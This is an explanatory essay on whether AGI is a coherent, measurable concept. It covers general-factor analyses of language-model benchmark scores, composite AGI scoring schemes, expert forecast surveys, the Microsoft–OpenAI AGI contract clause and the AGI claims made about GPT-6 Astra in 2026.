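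For the same reason, g doesn't capture what all members of a species have in common. Almost everyone learns to speak a language, which no other animal does, but an ability that everyone had to the same degree would contribute nothing to g. If general intelligence is what separates people from chimpanzees, comparing people with one another is an odd way to study it.

The IQ scale also can't be extended beyond the human range. Test makers set scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. On an exact bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or higher, and there are only about 8 billion people. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, but no test result could make that number meaningful, because the scale only compares people with other people. Critics are right to reject forecasts that extend it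 to superintelligence.

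## Whether AI test scores rise and fall together

Researchers can look for something like g in AI by analyzing models' scores on AI tests the way psychologists analyze people's scores on mental tests. Several groups have done this since 2023 and found that models that do well on one test usually do well on others. This pattern is often stronger than in people. It is evidence against the claim that nothing general improves when AI improves, but it doesn't show what the general thing is.

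### How to find a common factor

Researchers start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, or standard test. Here is an invented example, with scores out of 100.

| | Coding | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| Model 4 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

Coding and maths scores correlate at 0.98, coding and biology at 0.85, and maths and biology at 0.76. If the three tests are rescaled so that their scores vary equally, the first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. Here it accounts for 91% of the variance, while three unrelated tests would give about 33%. The ranking of models still varies by test, since Model 4 is the best overall but scores lower than Model 3 in biology.

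### What the studies found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models and concluded that their abilities were "not monolithic". Three factors explained the scores better than one did: comprehension, reasoning, and skill at predicting the next word of a text. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took a much larger sample of models from a public website and found a strong general factor. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that they needed only a few components to predict how new models would perform.

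Two newer analyses also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten popular benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) studied how the factor changed as companies released new models.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
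| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component, nearly 80%; first three, about 97% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |

In people, g accounts for roughly 40–60% of the variation in test scores. Ilić and Gignac think their figure for AI models is higher partly because AI tests are so reliable. The tests often have hundreds of questions, and models don't get tired or lose concentration. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.73 to 0.63, still above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people.

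The correlations also depend on the choice of tests. None of Ilić and Gignac's tests measured spatial ability, and some were almost duplicates, such as European history and US history, whose scores correlated at 0.97. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes from its own result that many benchmarks measure the same thing. But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because scores also correlate across subjects. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other subjects, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different ones.

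Burnell and colleagues' three factors also conflict less with the idea of a general factor than they seem to, because they correlate with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51, much as the broad abilities beneath g do in people. And Ilić and Gignac found that a model with a single factor fitted their data poorly. They got an acceptable fit only after adding a second factor for knowledge and reading and allowing for extra similarity between three pairs of tests.

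Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting the next word (−0.50). Few users care how well a chatbot predicts the next word of a newspaper article, so the trade-off matters little in practice. But it is hard to reconcile with a single measure of AI ability, because it shows that a change to a model can raise one ability and lower another.

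### One number for 179 models

Benchmarks wear out quickly. Once the best models score close to 100%, a test can't distinguish between them, and developers move on to harder ones. Old and new models have therefore often never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores. They filled the gaps with a formula:

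score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability.
- σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

In the formula, a model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so their predicted scores on WinoGrande are 83% and 93%. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4 only about 4%.

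The single capability number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also predicted a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. Ho and colleagues fitted this relationship on about 60% of the models for which they had time horizons and checked it on the rest, where capability accounted for 85% of the variation. The median for individual benchmarks was 62%. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

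Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' scale, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, like the zero on a Fahrenheit thermometer. In Ho and colleagues' original units, GPT-5's capability is 1.66 times GPT-4's. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the formula's predicted scores unchanged but lowers that ratio to 1.40. So it still makes no sense to forecast that AI will become twice as intelligent.

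Such changes don't affect comparisons between gaps. OpenAI's o1-mini, for instance, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 wherever the zero is set. A forecaster can therefore meaningfully predict another jump as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Dominance alone couldn't measure such gaps. But the size of a jump depends on the formula and the benchmarks, so it can change even when no model has. Ho and colleagues point out, for example, that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would count it twice. They also admit that it's unclear what tasks a system two such jumps ahead could perform.

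### Claudiness

Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity, but they say one number can't fully describe AI capabilities. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for a pattern in such differences. The first component captured about half the variance in a large and varied set of recent benchmarks. Models scored high on a second component, of borderline statistical significance, if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced maths. A colleague of Burnham's recognised these as Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, which had not made its models exceptional at maths.

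The pattern has partly lasted. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), recent Claude models are still better at software than their overall index suggests. But the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point of their overall index. This looks more like the result of a company's priorities than of a fixed trade-off between coding and maths.

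Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can score low on its overall index even if they are very capable in their field. Someone who watched only that index could miss a model that was exceptionally good at hacking but mediocre at everything else. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity.

### Whether the factor is fading

Krakauer argues that AI's common factor peaked around the start of 2024 and has since weakened as developers built models that specialise in step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the share of variance on four benchmarks that the first component explained among the models released in each period.

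| Release period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The fall is hard to interpret because the last period has only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges. Correlations also tend to shrink when researchers compare models that are close in ability, just as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than in the general population. When Krakauer instead added models one by one in order of release, keeping the earlier ones, the first component's share of the variance hardly changed, peaking at 95.5% and ending at 93.3%.

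After Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks, the 10 remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and 7 were negative. He takes this as further evidence of specialisation, concluding that the general factor had been hiding trade-offs between groups of skills. But removing a component that weights five tests about equally forces the remaining scores to cancel out, so their average correlation would be about −1/4 even without trade-offs. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition maths and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. These pairs suggest that narrower abilities exist beneath the common factor, as they do in people, although 19 models are too few to be sure.

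His analysis of release dates is more useful. Later models are better at almost everything, which would produce positive correlations even between unrelated skills. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. Krakauer therefore estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose with release date, and analyzed only how far each model scored above or below that trend. The average correlation among the five benchmarks was still 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. So models that are unusually good for their date at one thing tend to be unusually good at others, which means the common factor reflects more than release dates.

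### Questions that are easy only for people

All these studies compare AI models with one another. A strong factor among models doesn't place models and people on the same scale, because tests that are hard for models may not be hard for people.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find simple. One shows several mugs of coffee and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to be consistently right over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time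 to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text.

Repetition alone would explain much of the drop from about 97% to 86%. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries will succeed on all four 88.5% of the time. Likewise, a job with 100 independent steps, each with a 97% chance of success and no chance to correct a mistake, would go right only about 5% of the time. The exam probably exaggerates how unreliable models are on easy questions in general, since Kelly and colleagues deliberately built it from questions that some model had got wrong.

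Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a single scale for people and machines. Systems of the same generation have produced new mathematical proofs, which almost nobody can do, but they sometimes miscount coffee mugs. Leaving visual puzzles out of the test would be another choice of weights. The exam is much weaker evidence against a common factor among models. The weakest of the 18 models was far less consistent than the best, and consistency might itself rise with general capability.

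### Averaging ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to put machines on a human scale anyway. In October 2025 they proposed a way to score AI systems against the well-educated adult in their definition of AGI. They took ten areas from the same hierarchy of human abilities that has g at the top:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
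- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each of the ten areas gets a score from 0 to 100%, and the AGI score is their average. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 58%, although GPT-5 got 0% for storing long-term memories.

Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for crippling weaknesses. A simple alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. Suppose two systems have taken four tests.

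| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 10 | 70 | 52 |
| 65, 65, 65, 65 | 65 | 65 |

The uneven system's geometric mean is the fourth root of 90 × 90 × 90 × 10, or about 52. The system leads by 5 points on the ordinary average but trails by 13 on the geometric mean.

Neither mean is right for every purpose. Suppose the scores are percentage chances of completing each step of a job. If the job needs all four steps, the uneven system succeeds 7% of the time and the even one 18%. If it needs only the first three, the uneven system succeeds 73% of the time and the even one 27%. Even when a job needs all four, a person or another machine might do the fourth. An AI system with one severe weakness could be useless as a personal assistant but extremely effective in a laboratory whose staff worked around it.

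Fourati measures balance by averaging over a range of means, from the arithmetic mean to ones that penalize low scores more than the geometric mean does. By this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. Fourati notes that these lower figures are closer to the models' results on two difficult reasoning tests, including GPT-5's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support for the measure, because a sufficiently hard test will give any model a low score, whether or not its abilities are balanced.

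The stricter means also have a technical problem with zeros. A single zero score makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. GPT-5 then gets a geometric mean of 16%, but this depends heavily on the number chosen. Using a number 10,000 times larger, which is still only 1% of a perfect score, raises the result to about 39%.

Forecasters should be careful with such a measure because improving a single ability can raise it sharply. Suppose developers raised GPT-5's score for storing memories from 0% to 30% and changed nothing else. The ordinary average would rise only from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. Fourati tried the same improvement and also found a large rise. A low score on a strict measure might therefore mean that AGI is far away or that it needs only one more improvement, and forecasters can't tell which without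 knowing how hard that improvement is.

The choice of average matters only for systems that score below 100% in at least one area. A system that scores 100% in all ten areas has an overall score of 100% under any mean, and under the ordinary average no other system does. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition therefore amounts to a list of ten standards that an AGI must meet. It may be the wrong list, and people can argue about what an educated adult should be able to do, but the definition is consistent and doesn't depend on intelligence being a single faculty.

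### A common factor without a common faculty

Burnham describes two worlds that could produce the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them. As with g in people, the correlations alone can't show which explanation is right. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise this objection to the search for g in AI.

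Burnham takes Claude's unevenness as slight evidence for the contingent world. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries, which they wouldn't need if one ability were enough for all of them. But even this isn't decisive, because practice in one field might also improve performance in others.

Computing power is an obvious candidate for a shared cause. Ruan and colleagues grouped models into families, each using one training recipe at different sizes. Within each family, the first component rose by about the same amount each time the computing power used for training was multiplied by ten. This held for families trained mainly on computer code and for those trained on many languages, though some recipes yielded more from the same computing power than others.

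Model size alone predicts much less. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the number of adjustable values in a model explained only about 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Training methods also matter. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, though their estimates for different model families ranged from no fall to fiftyfold.

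A shared input can make many skills rise together even if they have nothing else in common. National income predicts the quality of a country's hospitals, roads and Olympic teams, though no single faculty produces all three. Someone who knew that a country's income was about to triple could still make sensible predictions about each. Forecasts about AI can work the same way. Ruan and colleagues used ordinary benchmark scores from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, and they didn't need to know whether the models had a single faculty.

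The third step of the argument against AGI, that no single quantity of general intelligence exists, is therefore only partly right. Nobody has found a single faculty of general intelligence in AI, and any scale that ranks both people and machines depends on a choice of tests that can be disputed. But engineers have a quantity that they can raise with more computing power and better methods, and it predicts a wide range of skills. Good's estimate of the cost of an ultraintelligent machine remains a guess, because none of these studies shows how high that quantity would have to be for such a machine.

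Which of Burnham's worlds we live in affects how far a forecaster can extend the curve. In the deep world, a company that trained a model to write software might also make it good at virology or persuasive lying without trying. In the contingent world, skills that nobody paid to develop would lag behind, and broad progress would last only as long as the investment did. Burnham expects capabilities to keep improving quite generally while investment continues. In either world, the evidence is best for the skills that benchmarks cover, and Ho and colleagues say their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The set doesn't test the ability to run a government or seize control of one, so a forecast that depends on those skills needs separate evidence.

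## What surveys, contracts and announcements show about the term

Researchers have estimated in surveys when AGI will arrive, two companies made a deal worth billions of dollars depend on it, and in September 2026 two technology executives said it had arrived. These cases show how well the concept works when people need it to settle something, and whether it fails as an incoherent concept would or only as a vague one would. They can't show whether intelligence is a single quantity.

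### Two questions, 69 years apart

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, collecting forecasts from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues in the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked one group when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another group when the same would be true of every occupation, which they called "full automation of labor". They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work that requires a human, such as jury service.

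| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% date in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

To get these dates, the researchers asked each respondent to match three years with three probabilities, fitted a curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. If four people put the chance by 2047 at 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%, the average would be 50%, although none of them thought the odds were even. Individual answers varied widely, but when the researchers asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, only 10% said "a lot".

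The gap of 69 years looks like a contradiction. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 also found a gap of more than 60 years. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured more physical work, or given dates for adoption despite the instructions.

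People are bad at this kind of question even when they know what it means, so the gap may not come from a confused concept. The same survey found that the way a question was asked had a large effect even when the definition stayed the same. When people had to give a probability for each of several fixed years, their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away, compared with 17 years for people who had to give a year for each of several fixed probabilities. The fixed-years version also usually asked about years no more than 50 years ahead, so a date as distant as 2116 probably depends in part on how the fitted curves continue beyond the answers.

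In the survey, about 68% of respondents also thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in the later journal version of the paper that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that the results reflect only those who were keen to answer.

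The survey's dates are now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. That was about 24 years earlier than the respondents' even-odds date, and people could check this without deciding whether the system was an AGI.

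### Later surveys and "minimal AGI"

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the survey of April and May 2026, LEAP defined AGI far more precisely than most surveys do. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform the 90th percentile of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

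The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that this happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the experts' chance by 2050 is only 40%, half of 80%. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, or 60% overall, so a rough interpolation has their overall chance reaching 50% in the late 2050s.

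Even this definition changes within the same post. A footnote describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", a higher standard than the 90th percentile. The panel also has to agree that the criteria have been met, so forecasters are partly predicting its members' judgment.

LEAP's question about a specific ability was much easier to check. Experts forecast how long a software task, measured in hours of human work, the best AI model would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

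Other groups expect human-level AI much sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who had entered its previous forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. But these people were far from a random sample. Epoch AI describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who think the technology might lead to horrible consequences, a common view among people who work on AI safety. Three-quarters of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction above 10%.

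Shane Legg, the Google DeepMind co-founder who helped devise the formula for universal intelligence, gives earlier dates, but for a less demanding milestone. In November 2026 Digg reported that Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, about an earlier interview, describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" also covers exceptional achievements, such as developing new scientific theories or composing symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years later.

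| Forecasters | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI authors, 2023 | The same for every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| AI Futures Project's forecasters | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | Median 2030 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals in every non-physical job at limited cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
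| Legg, November 2026 | AI handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 65% before 2028 |

Definitions explain only some of the spread. If minimal AGI came in 2028, Legg's full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. That is still at least 16 years before the LEAP experts' median, even though a machine that can do everything the best human minds can do should easily outperform most professionals. The LEAP panel's cost limit may account for a few of those years. The rest looks like a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

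Legg's proposed test is also much stricter than the word "minimal" suggests. A system would have to pass every typical cognitive task, and then teams of people with full access to its workings would have to search for months without finding a weak point. This avoids the problem of weights, since strength in one area can't make up for failure in another. A model that sometimes miscounts steaming coffee mugs would fail even if it had proved many theorems. Legg had earlier explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the test has to be broad because AGI is by definition about generality, although performance at something specific is much easier to measure.

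*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, and that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Forecasts of narrower events can be scored, however. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts of the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

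### A trigger in a contract

A vague term is a much bigger problem in a contract that depends on it than in a survey. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. As Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which referred to outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". This gave the two companies no way to tell when OpenAI had achieved it.

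In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, this condition was added to the requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

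The test had the advantage of a specific number, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a modest chatbot with a billion subscribers, while a machine that could do every human job might earn its owner very little if rivals sold equally good ones at cost. Because the test concerned what the systems were able to earn, someone also had to judge whether they could earn that much. Fortune (2025) reports that only OpenAI could make that decision until October 2025, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

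The two companies then changed the procedure. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced that month, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI. A great deal depended on the panel's verdict:

- OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's verdict or through 2030, whichever came first.
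- Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, although it could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI came earlier.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it hadn't changed. The terms Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April no longer rely on either. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison took these terms to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported this. In July Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised their partnership again and that Microsoft had given up exclusive access, though the April terms had already ended it.

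This is good evidence that AGI makes a bad contractual trigger. Two companies with expert lawyers and strong reasons to get the definition right tried a profit test, then a panel, and ended up with fixed dates. But a clear trigger could have caused some of the same trouble. If a contract ended when a person first set foot on Mars, both sides would know what that meant, but they still couldn't plan their revenue because they wouldn't know when it would happen. When the companies gave their reasons in April, they cited flexibility and predictability and didn't say that AGI had no meaning.

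### The announcements of 2026

In February 2026 a comment in Nature argued that human-level intelligence was already here. In July Yann LeCun again dismissed the "general" in "artificial general intelligence", an issue he had argued about with Demis Hassabis the previous December. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called this the beginning of "the AGI era" and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived."

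AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or said what evidence would count, so it checked Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the years. The results were impressive but uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar environments, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, though the makers of ARC-AGI-3 warn that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was an AGI. Nobody had tested Astra directly on many of the older proposals, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

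AGI Society also separates what Astra can do from what OpenAI's systems can do together. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra helped formalise and verify it. If AGI means one system that can do everything, a company can't claim it by adding up the achievements of several. The distinction matters less for most forecasts, because people could use the same systems together.

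Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, responded to Huang with a more specific standard. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Andrew Ng, who regards AGI as a term of hype, had also proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). These standards may be too high or too low, but anyone who adopts one can discover that their claims about AGI were wrong.

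LeCun objects to the word itself, so no test score would have satisfied him. Ben Goertzel, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, had different objections. He told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is a strange one to make about a machine meant to do what people can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas offers a possible explanation in the same article. He thinks many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or wonder whether the system is conscious, although how capable a system is and how general it is are separate questions.

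*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows that whether current systems count as AGI depends heavily on the definition. It used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on performance. It failed under those based on a human-like range of abilities or on learning new skills, and economic definitions could not settle the question without evidence that AI was replacing human labour. Newer evidence could change some of these results but would be unlikely to make them all agree.

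### Whether the looseness serves the sellers

Some critics think this confusion is no accident. Hanna and Bender write that definitions of AGI vary "in ways that primarily suit the economic arrangements" of those trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. They note that Mark Zuckerberg admitted to having no "one-sentence, pithy definition", and that OpenAI's former chief scientist led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" They argue that the vague promise of AGI has helped attract public money and motivate limits on AI regulation, including a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives had passed. In their view, anyone who hears a promise or threat of AGI should ask which social problems the speaker wants to hide.

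The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, made a similar case in 2025. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. It argues that if AGI is always about to arrive, companies can keep raising money for chips and data centres, and governments have an excuse not to address the harm existing systems do. The institute makes the same charge against warnings of extinction, saying they present flawed systems as all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China.

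Some of the record fits this reading well. On the day OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune described AGI as AI that "surpasses humans at many tasks", which many products already do. The timing of Brockman's statement is also suggestive. Before the end of April, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel and had expensive consequences. By September, Brockman, OpenAI's president, could say that AGI was here without setting off that process. But Astra was also a much better model than its predecessors, so the timing proves little on its own.

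Other parts of the record fit less well. The term's vagueness caused serious trouble for OpenAI and Microsoft, so they kept trying to define it more precisely. Their interests also conflicted, since an early declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations and deprived Microsoft of its rights. And the term didn't begin as a sales pitch. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s people considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines "a nutcase".

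AI Now also relies on AGI having some meaning. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Those researchers could not have doubted this if the word meant nothing. The institute's best historical evidence is the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American programme of the 1980s that spent a billion dollars of public money on hopes of broad advances in AI and failed even by its own standards. The programme is a fair warning that governments can overpay for promises. Todd's more recent scores are evidence on the other side, because over the past 18 months the companies' forecasts were less wrong than most others.

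Even knowing exactly who profits from a forecast doesn't show whether it is true. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes this point about definitions, comparing them to a safety standard written by the company it regulates. Such a standard is suspect and the public needs independent checks, but it could still be correct. The same is true of an oil company's forecast of demand for oil.

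### Driving to the Bay Area

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who works on AI safety, offered a more charitable explanation. He compared pursuing AGI to driving to the Bay Area. A destination can be clear from far away and less clear up close without being incoherent. A driver in Chicago can choose a road knowing only that the destination is "the Bay Area". Once the car reaches Oakland, two passengers may disagree about whether they have arrived, even though they agree about exactly where they are.

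The arguments over Astra look a lot like this. Goertzel and Brockman disagree far more obviously about the label than about what the model can do. Helen Toner makes a similar point when she describes AGI as a fuzzy cloud. The comparison also explains more directly than the commercial reading why announcements and denials have multiplied as AI systems have improved.

But the term was never very clear when AGI was far off, either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. How much this vagueness affects a forecast depends on the length of the period over which AGI could be said to arrive. On Legg's scale, it takes three to six years to go from minimal to full AGI. If the period instead starts with the first large language models, which Agüera y Arcas counts as AGI, and ends with Legg's full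 AGI in the early 2030s, it lasts roughly a decade. That is long enough to ruin a forecast of AGI "by 2028", but it hardly affects one about the end of the century.

The comparison is also limited because the Bay Area exists. Explorers who set out for El Dorado, which did not exist, also had a clear idea of their destination and argued about it more as they travelled. Irving shows that a coherent concept can blur, so critics need more than disagreement about whether AGI is here to prove that the concept is incoherent. Forecasters need evidence about machines to show that machines will reach AGI.

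Both hopeful and fearful forecasters can make the serious mistake of using an easily met definition of AGI to predict when it will arrive and a more demanding one to predict its consequences. Suppose someone predicts minimal AGI by the end of 2027 and then says that AGI will cure every disease or take control from humanity. Minimal AGI only has to handle the tasks most people typically perform, and most people can't do either of these things. If the Nature comment is right, human-level AI has already existed for months, and neither abundance nor extinction followed at once. That counts against predictions that either would immediately follow human-level AI in the comment's sense, but it provides little evidence about forecasts that depend on machines far more capable than Astra.

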